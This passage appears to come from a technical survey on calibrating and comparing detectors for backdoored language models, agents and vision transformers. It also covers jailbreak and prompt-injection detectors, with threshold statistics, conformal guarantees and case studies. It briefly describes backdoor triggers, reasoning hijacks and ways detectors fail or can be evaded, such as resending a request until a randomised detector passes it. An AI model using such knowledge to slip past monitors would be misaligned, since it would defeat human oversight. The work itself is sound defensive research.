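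On a small test set, this also makes the detector look better than it is. With 100 clean inputs, the loosest threshold that gives a measured FPR of 1% is the second-highest clean score. On average, about 2% of new clean inputs would exceed it. For detector A, the measured TPR would average about 0.44, although the true TPR at an FPR of 1% is 0.37. With 10,000 clean inputs, the bias almost disappears.

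The true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate is also less precise than AUROC because it depends on a few extreme scores. With 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, the standard error for detector A is about 0.13 for TPR and 0.02 for AUROC. With 10,000 of each, the standard errors are 0.015 and 0.002. A small test may therefore be able to separate similar detectors by AUROC but not by TPR, even if TPR is the measure a defender needs.

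Some detectors produce too few distinct scores to reach a given FPR. In the small example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the possible FPRs include 2% and 10% but nothing in between, so a limit of 5% means operating at 2%. *IDEA* reports an extreme case from a side experiment with SCALE-UP, which checks whether the agent's action survives a change in image brightness. So many clean steps had the maximum score that the threshold was set at that maximum, and the detector never raised an alarm.

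A threshold chosen on the test set always meets its target false-positive rate there, so it gives no evidence of whether clean scores will shift between calibration and use. TeCo's clean scores did shift, and thresholds set on backdoored models led it to flag 55% of clean images on a model without a backdoor. Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data and found that, in a test with agents that use software tools, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-positive rate gave 19% to 20%. If Gao had chosen them on the test data, the reported rate would have been 10%.

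## Setting the threshold from clean data before the test

Clean inputs are enough to set a threshold that controls the FPR, but not to estimate the TPR. Xian and colleagues point out that proving how many triggered inputs a detector will catch requires some assumption about those inputs.

### Constants and the normal curve

The simplest rule is a constant, such as ConfGuard's limit of 10 consecutive high-confidence tokens. This assumes that clean outputs rarely contain longer runs, whatever the model or task. A model that quotes a standard software licence could produce a longer run without any trigger, and the operator would have to measure the FPR to know it. A constant can be unreliable, as with TeCo, whose accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 with a threshold of 1.

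A constant can also come from theory. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes InertiaGuard, a detector for models that reason about an image before they answer. It targets attacks in which a trigger in the image makes the model switch from a correct line of reasoning to the attacker's answer. InertiaGuard calculates belief inertia by adding up the entropy of the tokens in a stretch of reasoning and subtracting the change in the model's belief about the answer. Belief inertia is low when that belief changes even though the model showed little uncertainty.

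Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for belief inertia from 50 clean reasoning traces instead of fixing it at 0. They prove that inertia cannot be negative if the model always chooses its most likely token and its belief before a step equals the average of its beliefs after all the steps it might take. In that case, raising an alarm only below 0 would never cause a false alarm. But real models need not meet those conditions. Clean reasoning can also have an inertia well above 0, so a hijacked chain may fall far below the clean range and still be positive, and a threshold of 0 would miss it.

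A defender who has scores from some clean inputs can assume that they follow a normal distribution and set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above their mean. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, image models that process a picture through many parallel "attention heads". It computes one score that rises when all heads concentrate on the same region and another that rises when some heads concentrate much more than others. Each score's threshold is its mean over 128 clean images plus three standard deviations, and the detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

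A normal variable has a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above its mean. Huang and colleagues therefore put the probability of a false alarm below 0.15%, but with two scores it can reach 0.27%. The actual false positive rates in the four main tests were 0.17%, 1.58%, 3.00% and 5.94%.

The assumption of normality explains only part of the excess. The FPR was highest for TrojViT, an attack that places several small patches on the image. In that test, the first score alone flagged 4.2% of clean images. Huang and colleagues also found that only 0.9% of the clean test scores were more than three standard deviations from their own mean in either direction. A threshold computed from the test images' own mean and standard deviation would therefore have flagged at most 0.9%. Most of the excess must come from the calibration images, which were nature photographs from a different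 dataset.

The rule can fail badly when clean scores are not normally distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, 1.8% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, 14 times as many as under a normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 10%.

Assuming a distribution lets a defender set the threshold above the highest score in the calibration set. With 128 normally distributed scores, the standard error of the threshold is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the realised FPR would usually be between 0.07% and 0.26%. Without the assumption, a defender would need at least 740 clean inputs to guarantee an average FPR of 0.135%, by the rule derived below.

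### From a percentile to a guarantee

An empirical percentile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For BEAT, their backdoor detector for chatbots, Yi and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from half of their benign prompts, about 100. They measured the FPR on the other half.

This rule is slightly too loose on average. Suppose the threshold is the 95th smallest of 100 clean scores, so five are higher. A new clean input is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. It exceeds the threshold if it ranks in the top six, which has a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. At a 1% target, the same calculation gives 2/101, which is the doubling of the FPR described earlier.

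The split-conformal rule corrects this. For n clean scores and a target FPR of α, compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest clean score, and the detector raises an alarm only for scores strictly above it. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite. For 100 scores and a 5% target, k is 96, and a new clean input exceeds the threshold with a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%.

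The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the new clean score are exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

1. If the new input raises an alarm, at least k of the other n scores are strictly below its own.
2. Sort all n + 1 scores. Each of the k lowest has at most k − 1 scores strictly below it, so at most n + 1 − k of the scores can have k or more below them.
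3. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability of an alarm is therefore at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).
4. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this is at most α.

The argument holds for any score distribution, even if some scores are equal. Without ties, the probability is exactly (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which falls short of the target by less than 1/(n + 1). That gap can matter at low targets. With 198 clean inputs and a 1% target, the average FPR is about 0.5%, while one more input raises it to exactly 1%. An evaluator can avoid the gap by choosing n so that (n + 1)α is a whole number.

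The threshold is finite only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 clean inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so a single triggered input included by mistake could raise it above the scores of most other triggered inputs.

Combining detectors increases the amount of clean data needed. *IDEA*, the study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, tried raising an alarm if either of two scores passed its own threshold, and gave each threshold half the target FPR. At a total target of 0.5%, each threshold needed at least 399 clean steps. The study had only 246 to 359, so the combination had no usable threshold at that target.

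Exchangeability also fails if the calibration inputs helped to fit the score. In IDEA's first stage, for example, the score is a distance based on the mean and covariance of the agent's internal state, which has 2,048 dimensions. The researchers estimated both from fewer than 2,048 clean steps. Every step used in the estimate then has exactly the same distance, so their distances can't be used to estimate how far new clean steps usually lie from the mean. The researchers took the threshold from separate steps. They also kept all steps from one app in the same part of the data, because screens from the same app resemble each other.

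### The FPR of a single calibration set

The split-conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a defender might draw. But a defender has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too high or too low for as long as the detector is in use.

For continuous scores, the distribution of the realised FPR is known exactly. For a randomly drawn clean input, the share of all clean inputs that score higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised FPR is this share at the threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest of the n calibration scores, where r = n + 1 − k, the realised FPR is therefore the r-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which has a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution.

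With 100 clean inputs and a 5% target, r is 5 and the realised FPR follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with mean 0.0495 and standard deviation 0.021. It exceeds the 5% target in 44% of calibration sets and is between 2% and 9% in nine out of ten.

Yi and colleagues found realised FPRs of 5% in both tests on a Llama model, and of 7% and 8% in the two tests on a Mistral model. Both the threshold and the test add sampling error to these figures. If the threshold was the 95th smallest of 100 scores and the test used another 100 prompts, the measured FPR has a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. All four results are within one standard deviation of that mean, so they are no evidence that BEAT raises more false alarms on Mistral.

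Zhang and colleagues used half as many clean inputs (50) for InertiaGuard, also with a 5% target. If the threshold is the 48th smallest of the 50 scores, the realised FPR averages 5.9%, but for one calibration set in ten it is below 1.7% or above 12%. Two detectors with the same target can therefore have different realised FPRs. The paper reports the TPR "at 5% FPR", where 5% is the target.

At a target FPR of 1%, the relative variation is larger. The table shows the FPR range for the middle 90% of calibration sets and the corresponding TPRs for the earlier example detector with normal scores. That detector has a TPR of 0.37 at an FPR of exactly 1%.

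| Clean inputs | Threshold | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest clean score | 0.05% to 3.0% | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.6% | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.84% to 1.17% | 0.35 to 0.39 |

With 99 clean inputs, two equally good detectors could easily differ by 0.2 in TPR because each threshold is set by a single clean score, the highest one. Using the same calibration set for both does not remove this noise, because the detectors may give their highest scores to different inputs. Repeating the comparison over many random splits reduces it.

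*IDEA* averages its results over 20 such splits. In the worst split, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean test steps (2.3%) at the 1% target.

A rough calculation shows that such a split is to be expected. Suppose there are 300 calibration steps and 300 test steps, and the threshold is the third-highest calibration score. When all the scores are ranked together, each of the top scores is about equally likely to come from either set. At least seven test scores (2.3%) exceed the threshold if the top nine scores include at most two calibration scores, which has a probability of (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or 9%. In 20 independent splits, the probability of this happening at least once is 85%. IDEA's splits are not independent because they reuse the same clean steps, but a worst split of 2.3% does not suggest that the rule failed.

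The actual FPR may vary more than the Beta distribution predicts if clean inputs come in groups. The 6,255 clean test steps in the 20 splits included only 1,526 distinct steps, from 427 apps. Resampling whole apps instead of steps gave a 95% interval for the FPR on the Popup attack that extended to 1.2%.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

A defender who needs a bound for the calibration set at hand can choose a stricter threshold. Xian and colleagues set the threshold λ so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

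F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The realised FPR is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin that allows for the difference between the sample and the true distribution of clean scores. If the margin is larger than α, they use the highest clean score as the threshold, but their theorem no longer applies.

The margin is large relative to low FPR targets. With the default of 1,000 clean inputs and δ = 0.05, it is 4.3 percentage points. At a 5% target, only seven of the 1,000 clean scores may lie above the threshold, so the average FPR is 0.8%. At that FPR, the example detector would have a TPR of about 0.34, compared with 0.64 at an FPR of 5%. For a 1% target, the theorem would require more than 18,000 clean inputs.

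A tighter threshold with the same guarantee follows from the binomial distribution. The realised FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r of the n clean scores fall in the top α of the true distribution, and the number that do so is binomial with parameters n and α. The defender chooses the largest r for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 clean inputs, a 5% target and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 39th-highest score. The average FPR is 3.9%, and the example detector's TPR is 0.59. Xian and colleagues' margin lowers the TPR more because it bounds the error at every possible threshold, while the defender needs a bound at only one.

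The smallest usable calibration set is the one for which r = 1 satisfies this condition, so that (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

| Target FPR | Clean inputs needed for the average guarantee | Clean inputs needed for 95% confidence in one calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

This explains the cautious threshold in Gao's study of activation monitors. At a 5% target, its 69 ordinary requests were enough to set the threshold at the highest score, but setting it at the second-highest would have required 93 requests.

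An evaluator who averages over many splits can use the average guarantee, since the errors of individual thresholds largely cancel out. An operator who will deploy one threshold has more reason to use the stricter 95% guarantee, despite its lower TPR. An evaluator comparing detectors should use the same type of guarantee for each, because at the same nominal target, a detector with the 95% guarantee would have a lower FPR and TPR than one with the average guarantee, even if their scores were identical.

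### How much clean data changes the ranking

More calibration data makes the FPR more predictable, and can also improve detection if some of it is used to build the score. *IDEA* uses half of its calibration steps to learn how much its changes to the screen and instruction usually affect clean steps, and the other half to set the final threshold. *IDEA* also repeats the experiment with smaller calibration sets. The table gives the average TPR at a 1% target FPR for IDEA and the Mahalanobis screen.

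| Clean calibration steps | IDEA, Grounding | Screen, Grounding | IDEA, Adaptive-Blend | Screen, Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.715 | 0.845 |
| 400 | 0.952 | 0.542 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| about 600 | 0.962 | 0.532 | 0.898 | 0.891 |

On Grounding, IDEA is far ahead of the screen at every size. On Adaptive-Blend, the screen leads with 200 steps and IDEA leads slightly with 400 or more. The screen uses these steps for little besides setting its threshold, so its performance drops less when data are scarce. IDEA's results with 200 steps also vary widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.31 on Adaptive-Blend, so an evaluator who used a single split of that size could have found either detector ahead.

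With 100 steps, IDEA's average TPR on Adaptive-Blend appears to recover to 0.78, but this result isn't comparable with the rows in the table because the researchers used a looser FPR target. They had to loosen it because only 50 of the steps set the threshold, and 50 scores can't guarantee an average FPR below 1/51, or about 2%. They also consider the difference small enough to be noise.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of calibration images for DetectViT from 16 upwards, with 10 random draws at each size. They conclude that variation between draws becomes negligible at 32 or 64 images. But their main results suggest caution, because when they doubled the number of nature photographs from 64 to 128, the FPR on TrojViT fell from 13.8% to 5.9%, while the TPR fell only from 93.4% to 90.8%. A small change in the threshold can more than halve false alarms while barely affecting the TPR.

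### Tied scores

The proof of the split-conformal rule allows ties, but ties can make the realised FPR much lower than the target. In the most extreme case, SCALE-UP never raised an alarm in the side experiment in *IDEA*. *IDEA* multiplied the brightness of each screenshot by 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score was the share of these four copies on which the agent kept its original action, so it could take only five values, from 0 to 1.

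With 1,000 clean calibration steps and a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the threshold is the 10th-highest score. At least 10 clean steps had SCALE-UP's maximum score of 1, so its threshold was 1 and no step could score strictly above it. SCALE-UP therefore flagged nothing. Its FPR of 0 met the guarantee, but it detected no backdoors. A test that compared the stability of the agent's actions under four rewordings of the instruction failed for the same reason.

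If the detector also raised an alarm when the score equals the threshold, it would flag every clean step with the maximum score, which could be far more than 1% of clean steps, so no fixed threshold on such a score can reach the target.

Tied scores are harmless if they are well below the threshold. IDEA gives the lowest possible score to about 95% of clean steps, but its threshold normally lies among the remaining 5%, whose scores differ.

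An evaluator can break ties at random by adding a random number to every calibration and test score. These numbers must be too small to change the order of scores that already differ. All scores are then distinct, and the average FPR is exactly (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Adding noise only to the calibration scores would not work, because all test inputs with the same score would still fall on the same side of the threshold.

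Random tie-breaking is equivalent to flagging only some of the inputs at the threshold. The detector from the first section, for example, gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. Flagging only score 3 gives an FPR of 2.2% and a TPR of 0.60. Flagging score 2 as well raises the FPR to 10% and the TPR to 0.90. To reach an FPR of 5%, the detector flags every input with score 3 and a random 36% of those with score 2. Its TPR is then 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.30, or 0.71. This point lies on the straight line between the other two points on the ROC curve, so an evaluator can calculate it without drawing random numbers.

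Randomizing decisions at the threshold makes comparisons fairer when one detector has a continuous score and another has only a few possible scores. Without it, the second detector may have to operate well below the target FPR and will appear to catch less than it could. But an evaluator should say that the result requires random decisions, because a deployed detector might not be allowed to make them. The same request could fail once and pass the next time, so an attacker could resend it until it passed. Deriving the random number from the request's text would make repeated verdicts consistent, but the attacker could still change a word and try again.

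Random tie-breaking also can't add information to the score. In an earlier experiment, *IDEA* tested a different version of SCALE-UP and used random noise to break ties. The realised FPR was 0.6% to 1.2%, close to the 1% target, but the detector caught at most 0.9% of fired backdoors, about as many as flagging steps at random would catch. A finer score would be a better remedy where one is available. For example, a detector could average the model's probability for its original action across the altered copies, instead of counting the copies on which the action stays the same.

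## Comparing detectors calibrated on different clean data

The split-conformal rule keeps the average FPR at its target only for clean inputs that resemble the calibration set. If one detector's threshold is set on textbook questions and another's on a chatbot's logs, two detectors reported "at 5% FPR" may raise very different numbers of false alarms in use. Calibration sets also differ in size and in how suspicious their clean inputs appear under the detector's score. Some calibration sets overlap with the data used to fit the score, or with the test set.

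### One target, two operating points

Suppose an evaluator tests detectors C and D on the same chatbot traffic. On clean requests, both detectors' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Triggered requests have a mean score of 2.0 under C and 2.3 under D, so D separates triggered requests from clean ones better.

Both developers aim for an FPR of 5%. D's developer calibrates on the traffic and gets a threshold of 1.645. C's developer uses curated prompts, which are short and tidy and score 0.47 lower on average. That gives a threshold of 1.175, and 12% of the clean requests in the traffic exceed it.

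| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on the developer's own kind of clean data | 5% | 5% |
| FPR on the traffic | 12% | 5% |
| TPR at the developer's threshold | **0.80** | 0.74 |
| TPR when both have an FPR of 5% on the traffic | 0.64 | **0.74** |
| TPR when both have an FPR of 12% on the traffic | 0.80 | **0.87** |

C appears to be better, but D catches more triggered requests at either realised FPR. Testing C on fresh curated prompts would not reveal the problem, because its FPR on those is 5%. Publishing the realised FPRs would reveal it, but would not show which detector is better. A reader who knows only that C catches 80% at an FPR of 12% can infer that it catches at most 80% at 5%, so it could be better or worse than D at that rate. To compare them, the reader needs the scores or the TPR at several thresholds.

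### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious prompts, layer by layer.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that prompts produce.
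- HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, looks only at the text. The tests covered four chat models and 12 families of jailbreaks.

The researchers set each threshold twice for a target FPR of 5%, once using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and once using about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. They then measured the FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and on 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

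With the Dolly thresholds, the FPR on ToxicChat was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, and reached 30% in one. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but 16 combinations exceeded that. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection measured as the average TPR over the 12 families.

| Detector on Llama-2 | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | FPR on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
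|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | **0.965** | 5.4% | 0.570 |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 0.954 | 4.0% | **0.705** |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 0.775 | 4.4% | 0.697 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 0.620 | 4.4% | 0.488 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 0.343 | 6.0% | 0.252 |

MTK falls from first place to third. With the Dolly threshold, it appears to catch far more jailbreaks than GradSafe, but it also raises three times as many false alarms. On another model, Vicuna, the Dolly thresholds give HiddenDetect, the probe and GradSafe similar detection rates, from 0.74 to 0.77, but their FPRs on ToxicChat are 10%, 16% and 26% respectively. With the ToxicChat thresholds, HiddenDetect's detection rate is 0.53 and the other two are at about 0.40.

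The size of the calibration set does not explain the difference. When the researchers calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, its FPR was still lower than with Dolly. Overlap may explain part of the difference, since MTK's stored prompts include 300 from Dolly, and the probe was trained on the same collection. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but new prompts in a familiar style can still get low scores. But windowed perplexity has no stored prompts, and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%, so Dolly must also be easier than real traffic.

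For some attacks, a small difference in FPR can greatly change the detection rate. One family, SAA, adds a specially built suffix to a harmful request. MTK on Llama-2 caught 11% of these prompts at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On 500 clean prompts, those two FPRs differ by 11 false alarms. The SAA prompts share a template, which probably gives them nearly equal scores. Inputs that share a backdoor trigger could also have nearly equal scores.

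### A default threshold on unfamiliar inputs

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who led the work on TeCo) re-evaluated 15 released prompt-injection detectors and two general language models prompted to act as judges. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to get tool outputs that were certain to be clean. Liu planted attacks in the data and replayed the same calls to get injected outputs. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code.

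At the default threshold of 0.5, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 79% on clean AgentDojo outputs and from 0% to 93% on clean τ-bench outputs. The next table compares four methods on a set of AgentDojo outputs with and without injections.

| Method | FPR at 0.5 | TPR at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 11.8% | 87.0% | 55.3% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
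| PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard looks slightly weaker than the Qwen judge, but at an FPR of 1% it detects almost no attacks. On BIPIA, the same 0.5 threshold gives PIGuard an FPR of 0.2%, and its TPR at 1% FPR is 95.1%, the highest of the 15 detectors. Its training data contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code samples, but none of the attack strings in this test.

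Liu set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the same clean outputs used for the evaluation, and notes that this "favors the detectors", since in deployment the threshold would have to be set in advance. At most five of the 585 clean outputs could lie above the threshold. For the Llama judge, a few high-scoring clean outputs made the threshold so unstable that the 95% interval for the judge's TPR runs from 27% to 75%. The ranking of the two judges is therefore uncertain, but PIGuard is far below both, with an interval that ends at 4.4%.

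A detector's FPR can also vary widely between kinds of clean text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 67% of clean τ-bench outputs. Sheltron, another detector, accepts a tag for the type of text, and changing that tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on τ-bench from 86% to 4%. Calibration inputs therefore need the same formatting and tags as deployment inputs.

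### What carries over to backdoor detectors

Neither study tested backdoor detectors. Jailbreaks and prompt injections work on models without a backdoor, and many of the detectors tested were trained on examples of attacks, which a defender against an unknown trigger does not have. Their TPRs therefore do not show how well a backdoor detector works. The problem with clean data still applies to backdoor detectors, because the FPR depends only on the threshold and the clean scores, but the size of the problem has to be measured for each detector.

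A threshold calibrated on one set of clean models can cause false alarms on others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines a model's weights and takes its threshold from the highest score among clean models trained with a single recipe. In a test that included other recipes, the scanner flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the scanner still caught all 50 backdoored models. Changing how the score is computed can therefore work better than moving the threshold.

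*IDEA* contains a case similar to the example of C and D. In an early split of its data, the same recorded task could appear in both calibration and testing. On the full-screen Adaptive-Blend trigger, IDEA caught 98.3% of fired backdoors and the Mahalanobis screen caught 94.9%. Both targeted an FPR of 1%, but IDEA's realised rate was 2.0% and the screen's was 0.9%. On the stricter split, the realised rates were 0.7% for IDEA and 0.9% for the screen, and IDEA's lead shrank from 3.4 points to 0.7, with detection rates of 89.8% and 89.1%. The splits also differ in other ways, and the early one was a single random draw, so the extra false alarms may not explain the whole change.

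### Calibration images from other datasets

Huang and colleagues found that mismatched clean data can still give usable thresholds. They calibrated DetectViT, their detector for vision transformers, on seven image collections unrelated to the test data, including photographs of food, pets and flowers. The table shows the range across the seven collections, with 128 images from each.

| Attack | TPR | FPR |
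|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.6% to 9.4% |
| TrojViT | 89% to 93% | 3.7% to 13.7% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.2% to 8.5% |
| BadVision | 91% to 97% | 0.2% to 5.8% |

The TPRs support the paper's conclusion that defenders can choose freely among such datasets, but the FPRs do not, because all of them exceed the intended maximum of 0.15%. On BadCLIP, the worst source gave 50 times as many false alarms as the best. No source was best throughout. PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, gave the lowest FPR on BadVision and the highest on TrojViT.

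DetectViT still leads regardless of the source. On the three attacks against classifiers, it had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than four of its five competitors with every source. The fifth, BackdoorIDS, had a lower FPR than DetectViT with two sources on TrojViT, but caught only 5% of the triggered images there. On BadViT and BadCLIP, the scores of clean and triggered images are so far apart that many different thresholds catch every trigger. If a competitor had nearly the same ROC curve, a change in FPR from 0.2% to 8.5% could easily decide which detector looked better.

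### Counting all the clean data

A fair comparison must count the clean data used to produce each detector's score as well as the data used to set its threshold. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, TeCo used no clean data for its score, while STRIP used 100 clean images from the test data and FreqDetector trained on up to 100,000.

This difference makes TeCo's results more impressive, since it used less data. But the comparison does not show which detector is better for a defender with 50,000 clean images. FreqDetector can train on those images, while TeCo can use them only to set its threshold.

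Detectors that share a calibration set may still use different amounts of clean data. The 14 main detectors in *IDEA* shared their calibration steps, but IDEA and the Mahalanobis screen also used a separate set of similar size to estimate the agent's normal internal state. A detector based on output entropy has nothing to fit, so it could have used the extra steps to set its threshold more precisely. That would hardly have mattered here, because the entropy detector caught almost no backdoors, but it could matter when detectors perform similarly. *IDEA* tested STRIP and three other methods separately, with 1,000 calibration steps each, and says that their results are not comparable with the main ones.

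The choice of data for the score can matter as much as the amount. MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues resampled these stored prompts and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection rate for SAA on the Mistral model varied from 0% to 100%. An evaluator should report which data went into the score and repeat the test with other samples.

### Sharing, splitting and recalibrating

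The simplest remedy is to give every detector the same clean inputs and let it divide them between fitting the score and setting the threshold. The number of inputs still favours some methods. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, InertiaGuard's detection rate stayed high with anything from 20 to 100 clean traces, while IDEA needs about 400 steps to do well on its harder attacks. Reporting results for two or three sizes of clean set would show this effect. Sharing the same inputs also cannot undo the earlier training of a released detector, such as PIGuard, that was trained on part of a benchmark.

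Dividing the clean data by source keeps near-duplicates from appearing in both the calibration and test sets. Yi and colleagues calibrated and tested BEAT on two halves of one benign set, so their realised FPRs do not show how the threshold would work on other traffic. Splitting by app, website or user is a harder test. *IDEA*, which split its data by app, also checked apps absent from the victim model's training data. IDEA flagged 0.2% to 0.8% of clean steps from those apps, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% from the others.

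The researchers also altered clean screenshots in six ways, such as adding noise or a harmless banner, without recalibrating. IDEA's FPR stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%. With the banner, a detector that used only one of IDEA's two measurements had an FPR of 1.4%. These changes are mild, and the researchers say the results are not evidence about new apps or layouts. Splitting the data by source can reveal that a threshold does not transfer, but the conformal guarantee still does not hold for a source that differs from the calibration data.

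If the evaluator knows where the detectors will run, recalibrating all of them on traffic from that setting addresses the mismatch, but it is hard to be sure that the traffic is clean. Suppose 20 of 1,000 logged requests contain a trigger and score higher than all the others. With a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the 10th-highest score, which belongs to one of those 20. The detector would then miss about half of later requests with the same trigger, although a lower threshold would catch nearly all of them without any false alarms. Traffic also changes over time, so even a new threshold has to be rechecked regularly.

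### An interval for the realised FPR

After any of these steps, the evaluator should measure the FPR on separate clean inputs from the target source and report it beside the TPR. A small test gives only a loose upper bound on the FPR, even if it produces no false alarms. If the true FPR is f, the probability of no alarms in n independent clean inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Zero alarms in 100 clean inputs are therefore compatible with an FPR of about 3%.

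When a detector raises at least one false alarm, the Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution to give an interval for its true FPR. Five alarms in 100 clean inputs give a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, and eight in 800 give 0.4% to 2.0%. For the earlier example detector with mean scores of 0 and 2, the TPR is 0.26 at an FPR of 0.4% and 0.48 at an FPR of 2.0%. Two detectors that each raised eight false alarms in 800 clean inputs could therefore differ considerably in TPR mainly because their true FPRs differ.

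Such an interval is too narrow if many inputs come from the same app or user, and it applies only to the source those inputs came from. If C's developer tested it on 10,000 curated prompts and 500 raised an alarm, the interval would be 4.6% to 5.4%, but the FPR on real traffic would still be 12%.

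## Comparing detectors that count different things as a detection

Two detectors with the same realised FPR on the same traffic can still be hard to compare, because their TPRs may measure different events. One evaluator counts every input with a trigger as a positive. Another counts only the inputs on which the backdoor fired, and a third counts single words. Evaluators also choose different negatives.

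### What a detector can find

| Event | Detectors that measure it most directly | What an evaluator needs to label it |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains a trigger | Input-based, such as ONION with one score per text | A record of which inputs received the trigger |
| The backdoor fired | Activation-based, such as IDEA and the Mahalanobis screen | A run of the model and a rule for success |
| The output is harmful or what the attacker chose | Output-based, such as ConfGuard | The attacker's target text, or a judge of harm |
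| The trigger is at a certain place | Word-level, such as the original ONION | The trigger's position |

An input-based detector cannot determine whether the backdoor fired. When Yi and colleagues tested ONION on prompts for three backdoored models, its results were identical for all three. ONION uses GPT-2 to compute its scores from the prompt text alone, so the backdoored models' behaviour did not affect them.

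ConfGuard looks for the attacker's text in the output, so Wang and colleagues count a sample as positive only if the output contains the complete target, such as a command that downloads and runs a script. An output that contained most of the command but differed in the last few characters would not count as positive. ConfGuard would probably still flag it, because it would contain a long run of tokens generated with high confidence.

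Papers that test the same detector can also count different events as detections. Yi and colleagues give each prompt one ONION score. Wang and colleagues use the original version, which deletes words, and count a detection only if the model's output then changes from malicious to benign. Park and colleagues apply ONION to the tokens of the model's output. ONION's TPRs in the three papers are therefore not comparable.

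Wang and colleagues' rule also makes ONION's errors hard to interpret. ONION was designed to find rare-word triggers such as "cf", but its TPR on them was 4% on a set of commonsense questions. It may have left the trigger in the prompt, or deleted it without stopping the malicious output. The FPR in that test was 37.5%, although a clean prompt with a benign output has no malicious output to change. Either the false alarms must have been counted by a different rule, or the negatives must include some triggered prompts.

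False positive rates for single words also differ from those for whole messages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean words, independently of each other, a clean message of 20 words has an 18% chance of containing at least one flagged word, and one of 200 words has an 87% chance. *MSDT* (2022), which proposes another defence for text, gives a range of −100 to 0 for ONION's word threshold. At −100, ONION deletes even words whose removal raises the perplexity, as long as the rise is below 100. A model may still handle a text correctly after it has lost a few harmless words, but an operator who blocked every message in which ONION deleted a word would probably block most traffic.

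### How the label can reverse a ranking

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 0.8. Detector X flags 95% of the triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires and 10% of those on which it does not. Detector Y flags 90% of both. If only fired backdoors count as positives, X leads by 0.95 to 0.90. If all triggered inputs count, Y's TPR is still 0.90, but X's is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

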